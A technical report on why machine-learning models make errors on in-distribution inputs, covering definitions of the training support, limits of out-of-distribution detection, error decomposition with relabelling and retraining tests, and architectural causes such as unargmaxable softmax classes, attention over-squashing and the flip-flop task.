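# Errors inside the training distribution: how model design and training cause them, and why they are hard to detect

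## What an in-distribution error is

An in-distribution error is a wrong output that a trained model produces on an input that its training data could have contained. The input can be ordinary, and the model may give the wrong answer a very high probability. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) reports a case with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. When asked only who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, the model consistently answered Scholastic Inc. When the same question followed a few sentences in the voice of a schoolchild who wants help with a big project, the model answered J.K. Rowling, the book's author, with a probability of 0.99.

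Larger models also err on everyday questions. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes a Mastodon user who asked four assistants (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral) whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions that hide an impossible premise behind irrelevant numbers. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of them, and eight models stayed below 30%. These rates do not show how often such errors happen in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote and selected the questions until a strong model failed on them.

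### The basic terms

The training distribution is the probability distribution that produced the training examples. It determines how likely each possible input is, even if nobody can write the distribution down. The training set is a finite sample from it. The support is the set of all inputs the distribution can produce, however rarely, and is usually far larger than any sample. A test set is a second sample from the same distribution, which developers keep out of training to estimate how often the model errs on new inputs.

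In arithmetic, the training distribution can be specified exactly. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to compute the greatest common divisor, or GCD, of two whole numbers. He drew both numbers uniformly from 1 to a million, so the support is the set of all 10^12 ordered pairs. The model that read numbers in decimal digits got 84.7% of a fresh test set right, but it returned 1 for practically every test pair whose GCD is 3. About 6.8% of random pairs have a GCD of 3, since the probability that a pair has GCD k is about 6/(π²k²). So the model fails on a pair such as 102,369 and 102,372, though nothing sets that pair apart from the millions of pairs it saw in training.

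A classifier is a model that picks one class from a fixed list. It computes a raw score z_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The largest of these numbers, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the standard confidence score. Because the exponential grows fast, a modest lead in raw score becomes a large lead in probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that the average MSP for wrong test answers was 86% on handwritten digits and 80% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

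A runtime monitor decides, while the model is in use, whether to accept each output. The simplest one compares the confidence score with a threshold. A confident error is a wrong output whose score is high enough to be accepted, so whether an error counts as confident depends on the threshold as well as the model. For language models, Simhi and colleagues used, among other scores, the probability of the answer's first token (a word or piece of a word). They chose the threshold that minimised the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it. Among errors on questions that the model answered correctly in another wording, between 10% and 40% still scored above the threshold. *HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), found a range of 9% to 43%. Both studies used models of at most 27 billion parameters and prompts chosen because they bring out such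 errors, so the percentages don't measure how common confident errors are in a working system.

### Two sets and four regions

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, sort inputs by means of two sets. The in-distribution domain, D_ID, holds all inputs from the distribution that produced the training set. The model scope holds all inputs on which the model is correct:

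D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f is the model and Ω is the function that assigns each input its correct answer. D_ID depends only on the data, but D_f depends on the model, so two networks with different weights have different scopes even if they trained on the same examples. An input can lie inside or outside each set, which gives four regions. Most of the examples below come from the same work, where the model is an image network trained on CIFAR-10.

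| | Model correct (inside D_f) | Model wrong (outside D_f) |
|---|---|---|
| **In-distribution** | an ordinary test photograph with the right label | an unmodified photograph of a frog with the wrong label |
| **Out-of-distribution** | a heavily over-brightened cat that the network still labels "cat" | a dinosaur, which is not among the ten classes |

Much work on runtime monitors tries to separate the two rows of this table. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector rejects inputs that the training distribution would not produce, and its designers hope that the remaining inputs are safe. It rejects the bright cat, so the system loses a correct answer. It also accepts the frog, which is more dangerous because the monitor then approves a wrong answer. Better OOD detection cannot fix this second mistake, because the frog is in-distribution and even a perfect detector would accept it. Guérin and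 colleagues simulated a perfect detector and confirmed that it accepts such errors. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel had already treated detecting wrong answers and detecting OOD inputs as separate problems. This report is about the upper right cell, where the input is in-distribution and the answer is wrong.

All of this assumes that Ω exists, meaning that each input has one right answer and the answer key contains it. The Harry Potter question shows how easily this assumption fails. Scholastic published the book in the United States and Bloomsbury in Britain, so if the key lists only Scholastic, a correct answer of Bloomsbury would be counted as an error. Such errors are label noise, and changing the model does not remove them.

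### Two senses of "in-distribution"

Papers use "in-distribution" in two senses, often without saying which. In the first, an in-distribution input is a typical one that resembles many training examples. In the second, it is any input in the support of the training distribution, however rare. Guérin and colleagues use both. Their formal definition of D_ID includes everything from the training distribution, but they describe in-distribution errors as errors on samples "similar to training data". *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) uses the first sense when it scores an input as suspect because it lies in a low-density region of the predicted class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that such an input may come from a low-density region of the training distribution itself, with no change of distribution. *Out-of-Support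 Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses the second sense and counts an input as outside the distribution only where the training density is zero.

In Charton's distribution of number pairs, (6, 9) lies in the support because both numbers are between 1 and a million, but the chance of drawing it is one in 10^12. A thousand epochs (Charton's unit of training) of 300,000 pairs each would include it with a probability of about 3 in 10,000. An error on (6, 9) is therefore in-distribution in the second sense only.

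Under a uniform distribution, however, every pair has the same probability, so (6, 9) is no rarer than (102,369, 102,372). It is atypical because few pairs have such short numbers. Pairs of one-digit numbers make up 81 of the 10^12 possibilities, while pairs in which both numbers have at least six digits make up 81% of them. Whether an input is typical therefore depends on which features we consider, here the number of digits, and the same input could be typical if we considered others. Whether an input is in the support doesn't depend on that choice.

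The frequencies can also change while the support stays the same. In a later experiment Charton drew his training numbers from a log-uniform distribution, which favours small numbers, over the same range. Both numbers were then below 10 in about 3% of the pairs, several hundred million times as often as before. If a model trained on the uniform pairs were used on log-uniform pairs, every input would still be in-distribution in the second sense, but errors that no test set of 100,000 uniform pairs would have shown could become routine. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives a condition based on the ratio of an event's probability in training to its probability in use. If the lowest such ratio, among all events with probability at least ε in use, is well above zero, a failure that matters in use cannot have been almost absent from training. For the pairs of one-digit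 numbers, the ratio is about 3 in a billion.

The rest of this report uses "in-distribution" in the second sense, and notes where a result depends on very rare inputs or holds only for typical ones. This sense can be very broad. If a camera adds a little random noise to every pixel, and the noise has no upper limit, then every possible image has some tiny probability and the support excludes nothing. Web text comes close to the same condition because it contains typing errors and pasted fragments. For photographs and prose, the second sense is therefore well defined but excludes little in practice, so it helps to ask how probable an input is as well as whether it is possible.

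### Why the boundary is fuzzy for images and text

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that the convex hull of the training set cannot settle whether a new image is in-distribution, because in high dimensions new points almost always fall outside it. If each image is a point whose coordinates are its pixel values, the hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, which for three points is the triangle between them. A new point inside the hull counts as interpolation and a point outside as extrapolation. The paper cites a theorem about points spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions. Unless the sample has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, the probability that a new point falls outside the hull approaches 1 as d grows. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates, so the threshold is roughly 10^459 training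 images, and the dataset has 50,000. Photographs do not fill a ball evenly, so the number only indicates the scale.

Balestriero and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images. They took larger and larger patches from the centre of each test image and counted how many lay inside the hull of the matching training patches. The share fell exponentially and became negligible long before the patch reached full size. It also fell quickly when they replaced the pixels with a trained network's internal features. With 10 of the 512 features, 92% of the CIFAR test images lay inside the hull; with 20 it was 21%, and with 30 almost none. Networks still classify most of these images correctly, so they conclude that whether an image lies inside the hull does not predict whether a model will be right.

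*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) also finds that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull, but not far from it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a point just outside the hull and close to known examples may be easier for a model than a point inside it where examples are sparse.

Test images come from the same source as the training images, so they lie in the distribution's support even if they fall outside the hull, which describes only a finite sample. Guérin and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer from the hull result that only the training images themselves are unambiguously in-distribution. (Their network was wrong on 127 of those 50,000 images.) An image can also lie inside the hull but outside the support. For example, a half-and-half blend of a cat photograph and a truck photograph lies inside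 the hull, but no ordinary photo collection contains it. The result does establish that a sample's geometry is not enough to determine whether an image is in-distribution, and for photographs nobody has the distribution itself to consult. *Dataset Interfaces* (2023) makes the related practical point that new images matching a dataset are hard to collect without the process that generated it.

Experiments with a known generator are valuable because they can prove that an error is in-distribution. Anyone can check whether a pair of integers lies in the support of Charton's distribution. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) gets a similar guarantee for pictures by rendering them with camera and light settings from fixed ranges. However, these experiments cannot show that a large language model fails for the same reasons. For such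 a model, the claim that an error is in-distribution usually rests on the judgement that a question about a car wash or a children's book is ordinary.

### What falls outside the subject

A model cannot give the right answer for a novel input. Li and colleagues describe a classifier for cats and dogs that receives an image of an airplane. It must be wrong, perhaps confidently, because its list of classes does not include airplanes.

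Shifted conditions change an input's appearance but not its right answer, as when rain or glare alters a street scene. The border between shifted and in-distribution inputs is gradual. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and 37.9%, and no step marks where the images left the distribution. Formal work often avoids the problem by recording where an input came from. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) counts an input as "out" if the second of two distributions generated it. If the two distributions overlap, the same photograph can be "in" on one draw and "out" on another. By the test of support it is in-distribution both times, so a wrong answer on it is an in-distribution error.

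Perturbations are small changes to an input, and an attacker may choose them to make the model fail. Even a small change can take an input out of the distribution. The last digit of a payment card number is a check digit that depends on the others, so changing any single digit produces a number that no bank issues. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) similarly cautions that if flipping one bit takes a string of bits out of the support, a measure of the model's sensitivity to that flip describes its behaviour off the distribution. Other small changes keep the input in the distribution. For example, moving a virtual camera slightly within its training range produces another in-distribution picture. If the model's label changes from right to wrong, that is an in-distribution error, even if an attacker found it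 by searching.

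## Tracing an error to its cause

A list of in-distribution test cases that a model got wrong does not show whether the remedy is better labels, more data, another architecture or a different way of training. To find out, the developer changes one of these at a time and notes which errors disappear. Relabelling comes first because it takes far fewer resources than retraining, and because some of the model's answers may have been right.

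### The four parts of the error

The standard split compares the trained model with three idealised predictors. Write R(f) for the error rate of a predictor f on new inputs from the training distribution. Let f* be the best predictor of any kind, f_F the best one that the chosen architecture can represent, f_n the one with the best fit to the n training examples, and f̂ the model that training actually produced. Then

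R(f̂) = R(f*) + [R(f_F) − R(f*)] + [R(f_n) − R(f_F)] + [R(f̂) − R(f_n)]

| Part | Term | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | R(f*) | errors that even the best possible predictor makes |
| Approximation error | R(f_F) − R(f*) | errors that would remain with unlimited data and perfect training, because the architecture cannot compute the right function |
| Estimation error | R(f_n) − R(f_F) | extra errors because the training examples are only a finite sample |
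| Optimisation error | R(f̂) − R(f_n) | extra errors because training ended at worse parameters than the best fit |

*The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, is the source of the last three terms, which it averages over random training sets. Training usually minimises a smooth loss instead of the number of errors. If that loss leads to parameters that make more errors than necessary, the excess is counted in the last term.

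Other works use the same names for slightly different quantities. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures optimisation error on the training set, as the gap between the loss reached and the lowest possible loss. Its terms add up to an upper bound on the error, so they are not shares of the error itself. Bottou and Bousquet measure optimisation error on new inputs, where it can be negative because a run that stops early sometimes does better than an exact fit. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that approximation and estimation error resemble bias and variance but are not the same.

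All four terms are averages over the whole distribution, but the tests below deal with single errors. For those tests, "cause" means the change that makes the error go away.

### Relabelling the failing cases

The developer asks people to label the failing inputs without showing them the recorded label or the model's answer. They may choose several labels or none. If they confirm the recorded label, the error is real and the developer moves on to the next test. Otherwise, either the benchmark is wrong or the input does not determine a single answer.

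Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how common label errors were in ten widely used test sets. They first flagged examples whose label was improbable given a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example (or each in a sample, for the two largest sets), and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them confirmed it. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. Error rates averaged at least 3.3% across the test sets and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for a collection of quick sketches. The rate for ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, was 5.8%.

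These figures were lower limits, because nobody checked the unflagged examples. On ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues flagged 5,440 images, so their method could not have found an error rate above 10.9%. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators go through the whole validation set and found a rate of about 12%. They also found objects from several classes in 33.3% of the images, so a model can lose a point for naming an object that is in the image. Another 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

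Wrong labels are much more common among the images a model fails on than in the dataset as a whole, because a right answer counts as a failure whenever the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the new annotations to check this and counted 11.1% of all labels as wrong. The share was 28% among the images that one ResNet-50 (a standard image network) got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 were the kind of failure a benchmark builder would hope to find, a correctly labelled image of a single object in which no model named anything present. Relabelling doesn't settle which labels are wrong, since two independent relabellings of ImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images.

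A developer who relabels only the failures will miss the cases where the model repeats a wrong label and is scored as correct. According to Guo, the median ImageNet classifier fails on 53% of the wrongly labelled images and repeats the wrong label on the other 47%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes an extreme case in a benchmark of scanned documents, where about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. If the test set has the same rate, a model that scores 98.8% must repeat wrong labels on at least 9.3% of the pages, even if all of its failures are on mislabelled pages. None of the four terms above includes these mistakes, because R measures disagreement with the recorded labels. A random sample of the answers scored as correct is therefore worth relabelling too.

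Wrong labels in the test set also suggest wrong labels in the training set, if the same process produced both. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tests an automatic score for finding wrong labels and reports the probability that a wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a right one. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, this probability was 0.99 when the wrong labels were random flips and 0.91 when they were real annotators' mistakes. Results on artificial noise may therefore overstate how well such tools find real mistakes.

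With language models, the fault can also lie in the program that grades the answers. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues asked physicists to examine questions where every answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. In three benchmarks built from public exercises and exams, the physicists attributed only 4 of 152 cases to the model. One grader rejected P/(3√6) because the key contained the equivalent √6P/18. Such faults are especially common among questions that the model fails every time, as Guo's results would suggest. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written by experts, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the physicists removed flawed questions and the team corrected the grading, but about a fifth of its answers were still wrong.

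### Retraining tests

The developer next retrains the same architecture on the same data with several new random seeds and counts how often each error returns. If an error returns every time, its cause is something the runs share. If it returns in only some runs, the others show that the architecture can represent the right answer for that input, and the training losses help to explain why the original run got it wrong. If the runs that get the input right also fit the training data better, the original run did not fit the data as well as it could have, which is optimisation error. If all runs fit equally well, the training data do not determine the answer for this input. This is underspecification, which counts here as estimation error. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* that changing the starting weights alone can bring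 failures back, so one or two reruns are too few.

Retraining with more examples from the same distribution directly tests for estimation error. If the error disappears, the sample was too small. If it remains, the larger sample may still lack the kind of example the model needs, because random sampling rarely supplies it. In Charton's experiment on greatest common divisors, doubling a sample of 300 million number pairs would raise the expected number of pairs of one-digit numbers from 0.024 to 0.049.

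Training on the failing cases gets around this rarity. The developer adds half of them to the training set with verified labels and tests the model on the other half. If the model improves on the withheld half, the training set had too few examples of that kind. If it improves only on the added cases, it has memorised them. If it cannot learn even the added cases, more data of this kind will not help, and the architecture or the optimiser is the more likely cause.

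Madan and colleagues show why the withheld cases matter. They trained networks to separate two classes of points in 100 dimensions, then added 20,000 failures to the 100,000 training points and trained again. Their search still found a failure near every correctly classified point it started from. They had expected this, because the failures came from the training distribution and adding them did little more than enlarge the sample slightly. Failing cases added to the training set can no longer serve as test cases, so the developer needs new ones after retraining.

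If a larger or different architecture trained on the same data removes an error, this suggests that approximation is the cause. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, illustrate this with points that form two interlocking crescents. Logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary between them, however much data it has, while a small neural network can follow the curve. Sometimes the architecture matters more than the size. In the flip-flop experiment, a small recurrent network solves a memory task on which transformers make occasional errors.

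Enlarging a network can also create errors. Bottou and Bousquet expect a larger family of functions to lower approximation error and raise estimation error. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that this trade-off suggests, but does not prove, that learning should be impossible for some architectures in use. A developer therefore can't predict from theory how a larger network will change the total error, and can find out only by counting errors on fresh test cases.

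In the last test, the developer keeps the data and architecture the same but trains for longer, changes the loss or lowers the learning rate (the size of each parameter update). Errors that disappear are optimisation errors. *Fast, Reliable, and Error-Bounded Option Pricing with Pretrained Neural Networks* (van den Berg, 2026) reports a case in which this test identified the cause. The network learns to replace a slow simulation of market returns. Each training target comes from N = 10 million simulated paths, so the size of its random error is known. This random error acts as label noise and gives an error floor of √(1/(6N)). The network's test error stalled at 4.5 times the floor with a constant high learning rate, but reached 1.11 times the floor when the learning rate fell during training.

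In van den Berg's analysis, the squares of the four parts add up to the squared total error. In units of the squared floor, the squared error fell from 4.5² ≈ 20.3 to 1.11² ≈ 1.2, so about 94% of the original squared error had come from the learning rate. A developer who saw only the stalled curve might have bought more data or built a larger network. The floor is rarely known for image classifiers and language models, so developers have to estimate it by relabelling.

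### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier sorts photographs of household waste into glass, metal, paper and plastic, and misclassifies 200 of 10,000 test photographs. The developers run each retraining test with ten random seeds and count an error as removed if it occurs again in at most one of the ten runs. From the third test on, they keep the doubled training set.

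| Test | Result | Cause | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel the 200 cases | in 60, the model was right or the photograph leaves the answer open | label noise: 60 | 200 − 60 = 140 |
| Retrain with new seeds | 90 errors return in nine or ten runs and 50 in two to eight; training losses are equal | none assigned yet | 140 |
| Double the training data | 44 of the 50 and 26 of the 90 disappear | estimation: 70 | 140 − 70 = 70 |
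| Train on half of the failing cases, test on the other half, then swap | 20 disappear while withheld | estimation: 20 | 70 − 20 = 50 |
| Use a larger network | 30 disappear | approximation: 30 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| Train the original network longer, with a falling learning rate | 15 of the remaining 20 disappear | optimisation: 15 | 20 − 15 = 5 |

Label noise accounts for 60 errors (0.60% of all test cases), estimation error for 90 (0.90%), approximation error for 30 (0.30%) and optimisation error for 15 (0.15%). Together they account for 195 of the 200 errors, leaving 5 (0.05%) unexplained.

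The developers also relabel 1,000 of the 9,800 answers that counted as right, and find 5 in which the model repeated a wrong label. At that rate, there are about 49 hidden errors among all 9,800, so the model's real error rate is closer to (140 + 49)/10,000 = 1.89% than to 1.40%. Because this estimate is based on only five cases, the true number of hidden errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 114.

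### Where the sorting misleads

The causes overlap, so the order of the tests affects the result. Suppose the developers try longer training on all 50 errors that were left before they enlarged the network, and 25 disappear, including 10 that the larger network also removes. If they test the larger network first, they attribute 30 errors to approximation and 15 to optimisation. If they test longer training first, they attribute 20 to approximation and 25 to optimisation. Rabanser and Papernot have the same difficulty when they split up the gap between a classifier that withholds doubtful answers and an ideal one. More capacity often shrinks two parts of that gap at once, so it is hard to attribute the gain to either. If the budget allows, developers should test the larger network and longer training both separately and together, and report the overlap as its own category.

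Retraining with a new seed can also remove one error and introduce another. The developers chose their 200 cases because the first run got them wrong, so almost any rerun will seem to fix some of them. In the example, each rerun might still make about 140 real errors, including the 90 or so persistent ones and about 50 others that differ from run to run. Choosing a run that gets the original 50 right would not improve accuracy on new inputs. For the same reason, the developers cannot attribute a fix to the larger network until they have compared it with reruns of the old one, and they need to count the errors it introduces as well as those it removes.

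### Models that the developer cannot retrain

Someone who uses a large language model through a company's interface can relabel its failures but cannot retrain it, and ten full retraining runs would be impractically expensive even for the company. Asking the same question several times gives some information. Ansari and colleagues report that GPT-5.6-Sol was right in 78.7% of attempts at the corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and that it answered 91.4% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. The 8.6% of questions that it always failed thus account for less than half of its 21.3% error rate, and the rest came from questions that it answered correctly at least once. However, repeated attempts use the same weights, so they show how much the answer varies during text generation and cannot replace a test with new training seeds.

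Open models allow closer substitutes. The research group EleutherAI released its Pythia language models in a range of sizes, all trained on the same public data in the same order, with checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). If an error disappears in the larger models of such a family, approximation error is a likely cause. If it disappears at a later checkpoint, the cause is less clear, because that checkpoint was trained for more steps and on more text. A developer can also fine-tune an open model on half of the failing cases and test it on the rest.

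These stand-ins are useful only if they make the same error as the model in question, so the developer has to check this first. Even then, the cause may differ. For example, a small model may fail on a question because it lacks capacity, while a large one may fail because the training text contained too few examples.

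## Errors that come from the architecture

An architecture can cause errors in two ways. Either no setting of its weights computes the right function, which is approximation error, or such a setting exists but training tends to miss it. More data and longer training might help only in the second case. A different architecture can remove the error in both cases, so the previous section's replacement test doesn't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires a proof that the original architecture could have given the right answer, or a set of weights built by hand that gives it. For most tasks people give large language models, nobody has such a proof, and the firm results concern single parts of a network or artificial tasks.

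### Classes that a model can never choose

A developer can check the output layer exactly. The rest of the network turns an input into a feature vector x, a list of d numbers. Each class k has a weight vector w_k of the same length, and the class's raw score is the dot product w_k · x. In a language model the classes are tokens, which usually far outnumber the features. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) mentions translation models with about 30,000 tokens and 1,024 features.

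Four classes and two features are enough to show the problem. Suppose training ended with these weights:

w_A = (4, 0), w_B = (−2, 3), w_C = (−2, −3), w_D = (1, 0)

| Feature vector x | A | B | C | D | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | −2 | −2 | 1 | A |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | B |
| (0, −1) | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 | C |
| (−1, 0) | −4 | 2 | 2 | −1 | B and C |

No feature vector can make D score higher than all of A, B and C. Because w_D = ½w_A + ¼w_B + ¼w_C, D's score is always the same weighted average of the other three scores, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. D's probability never rises above about 26%, and at that point A has 37%. If D is the right answer, the model gets the input wrong whatever its earlier layers do.

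Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved the general rule that a class whose weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the others always has a lower score than at least one of them. Here D lies inside the triangle formed by A, B and C. Moving w_D to (0, 4) would put all four classes at corners, and each could then win, so the arrangement of the weights matters as well as the number of features. With three features, four points normally form a pyramid, and every class can win. A bias (a constant added to the score of one class) can also let D win. If D had a bias of 1 and the others none, D would win at x = (0, 0). Having few features still limits the possible rankings. Grivas and colleagues show that four classes and two features allow only 12 of the 24.

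Demeter and colleagues looked for the effect in small language models with 50 to 200 features, comparing words that their search placed inside the hull with the rest. For each word they recorded the highest probability it reached on the training text, then averaged the top 500 words in each group. In a recurrent model with 50 features, this average was 0.004% for the inside words and 44.3% for the others. Rarity alone does not explain the gap, because a simple model based on counts of three-word sequences gave the inside words 20.7%. The effect faded as the number of features grew. In a stronger model with 200 features, the inside words reached 40.0%.

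Grivas and colleagues then tested 150 published models with an exact method. For each token that a quick search could not settle, they used a linear programme to check whether any feature vector gives that token the highest score. If none does, the model cannot predict the token. They found no such tokens in seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2, but some in 13 of 143 translation models. Most were stray characters or garbled fragments that would hardly affect a translation. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same test to two more transformers and found none. These models are old, but the test works on any model whose output weights are available. Many image classifiers do not have this problem because they have more features than classes. ResNet-50, for example, has 2,048 features for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

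Some tokens may be able to get the highest score only if the earlier layers produce a feature vector that they rarely produce. Grivas and colleagues suspect this happens but did not test it. In three translation models that differed only in their random seed, the quick search could not determine whether 8, 3 and 366 tokens, respectively, could ever get the highest score.

### Long inputs that become indistinguishable

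A transformer can also lose information before the output layer. Through attention, each position in the text collects information from itself and earlier positions. An attention head scores each of these positions, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and takes the weighted average of the positions' value vectors. The model then predicts the next token from a single vector, the final layer's output at the last position.

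Averaging makes a single token count for less as the text grows. If an attention head gives equal weight to 600 ones and a single zero, the average is 600/601, or about 0.998. Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the values just below 1 are 1/256 apart, so the average rounds to exactly 1, as it would if the zero were missing. The loss is less simple in real models, which have many heads with unequal weights and also pass each position's own vector forward.

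*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for whole transformers. It compares a sequence with a copy in which the last token is repeated once more. If information about position fades with distance, the two final vectors move closer together as the sequence grows. Once the difference is too small for the number format to express, the model must give the same answer to both. If the repeated token is a one and the model is asked to count the ones, at least one of the answers is wrong. In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the difference was near the limit of precision after about 50 repeated digits, but it shrank more slowly when the digits varied.

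Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero. The model began to answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first and it was asked for the first digit. They explain this by counting the routes from each token to the final vector. Earlier tokens have more routes because information can move only forward. With five tokens and three layers of attention, there are 15 routes from the first token to the last position and one from the last token. Their formula gives an upper bound on a token's influence and treats the attention weights as fixed.

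The Gemini result is weaker evidence for the theorem than the Gemma measurements, because it shows only the answers. Those answers improved considerably with a hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1, so the zero must still have been recoverable at those lengths. For Gemma, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) continues this line of work and tries to change the routes. Such errors are in-distribution only in the broad sense that includes very rare inputs, such as a row of 300 ones in web text.

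### The flip-flop experiment

Transformers also make errors on tasks that they provably can represent. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, demonstrated this with an artificial language for storing one bit. (A quadratic network trained on concentric spheres, which a later section describes, is another example.) A string in this language consists of pairs, each an instruction followed by a bit. The instruction w writes the bit to memory, i means that the bit should be ignored, and r reads the memory, so the bit after r must equal the bit after the most recent w. For example:

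w 1 i 0 r 1 w 0 i 1 i 1 r 0

The first pair sets the memory to 1, and the ignored 0 leaves it unchanged, so the first read gives 1. The next write sets the memory to 0. The next two 1s are ignored, so the last read must give 0. A model that answers 1 there has copied either an ignored 1 or the outdated 1 from the first pair.

The training strings had 512 symbols, or 256 pairs. Each string began with a write and ended with a read, and the other 254 instructions were drawn independently, with an 80% chance of ignore, 10% of write and 10% of read. The bits after w and i were random, so Liu and colleagues scored the models only on the bits after r. Their standard model was a transformer with six layers and 19 million parameters, which they trained for 10,000 steps, using 16 fresh strings per step.

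The standard model made no errors on 1,000 new strings from the same distribution, which contained 26,508 reads. Liu and colleagues then changed the frequencies of the instructions. Ignores made up 98% of the randomly drawn instructions in 100,000 "sparse" strings, which leaves long gaps between writes and reads, and 10% in 3,000 "dense" strings. Each set had about 350,000 reads, and the transformers made scattered errors on both. The error rate varied greatly between random seeds, and even between moments in the same training run. The errors did not cluster at any one distance between write and read.

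For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory as it goes. It had one layer and 133,000 parameters, and it trained for 500 steps on a twentieth of the data. It made no errors on the sparse or dense strings in any of 100 runs.

Liu and colleagues call the sparse and dense strings out-of-distribution, although they also note that the training distribution can produce every valid string. By the definition used here, errors on these strings are in-distribution, but the inputs are extremely rare. If a string's only write is the first pair, the model must retain that bit for the whole string. The training distribution produces such strings with probability 0.9^254, about 2 in 10^12, while the sparse distribution produces them about 8% of the time. Dense strings are even rarer in training, where the chance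 that a string has 25 or fewer ignores is below one in 10^120. The experiment shows that a model can score perfectly on typical strings and still make errors elsewhere in the support, and that the architecture affects whether those errors occur. It does not show that transformers often fail on typical strings.

### Why the transformer misses a function it can represent

Liu and colleagues proved that two layers with one attention head each are enough for the task. The lower layer marks the positions at and directly after each write. The upper layer gives position j a score of j/512, plus 1 if it is marked, so the latest marked position scores highest. But the scores of neighbouring marked positions differ by only 1/512, so the head must multiply the scores by about 2,350 before the softmax to give the right position 99 times the weight of its neighbour. Such weights exist, but typical training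 strings don't force the model to learn exactly this solution.

*Unique Hard Attention* (2025) gives a more pessimistic explanation, arguing that soft attention with fixed numerical precision cannot locate the most recent write. The two results are compatible because the hand-built solution is for a chosen length, and a longer string needs a larger multiplier and finer position values. The transformer can therefore represent the function if the training distribution has a maximum length, as it does here, but not if strings can be arbitrarily long and precision stays fixed.

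One way in which a trained transformer fails is diluted attention. Suppose the right position has a score g higher than each of the other T − 1 positions. Its weight is then

1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−g))

With a score gap of g = 5, the right position gets 94% of the attention weight among 11 positions but only 23% among 512. Raising it to 99% among 512 takes a gap of about 10.8. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every attention weight must shrink in proportion to 1/T as the number of items, T, grows. At a fixed length, larger model parameters can still produce the necessary gap.

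Dilution does not always change the answer, because a head can store ignored bits in a form that later steps discard. Then only the writes compete with one another. A training string has about 26 writes on average and a dense string about 115, so a head that separates the latest write from 25 others may fail to separate it from 114. This would explain how errors can occur on dense strings even though the distance between write and read is short.

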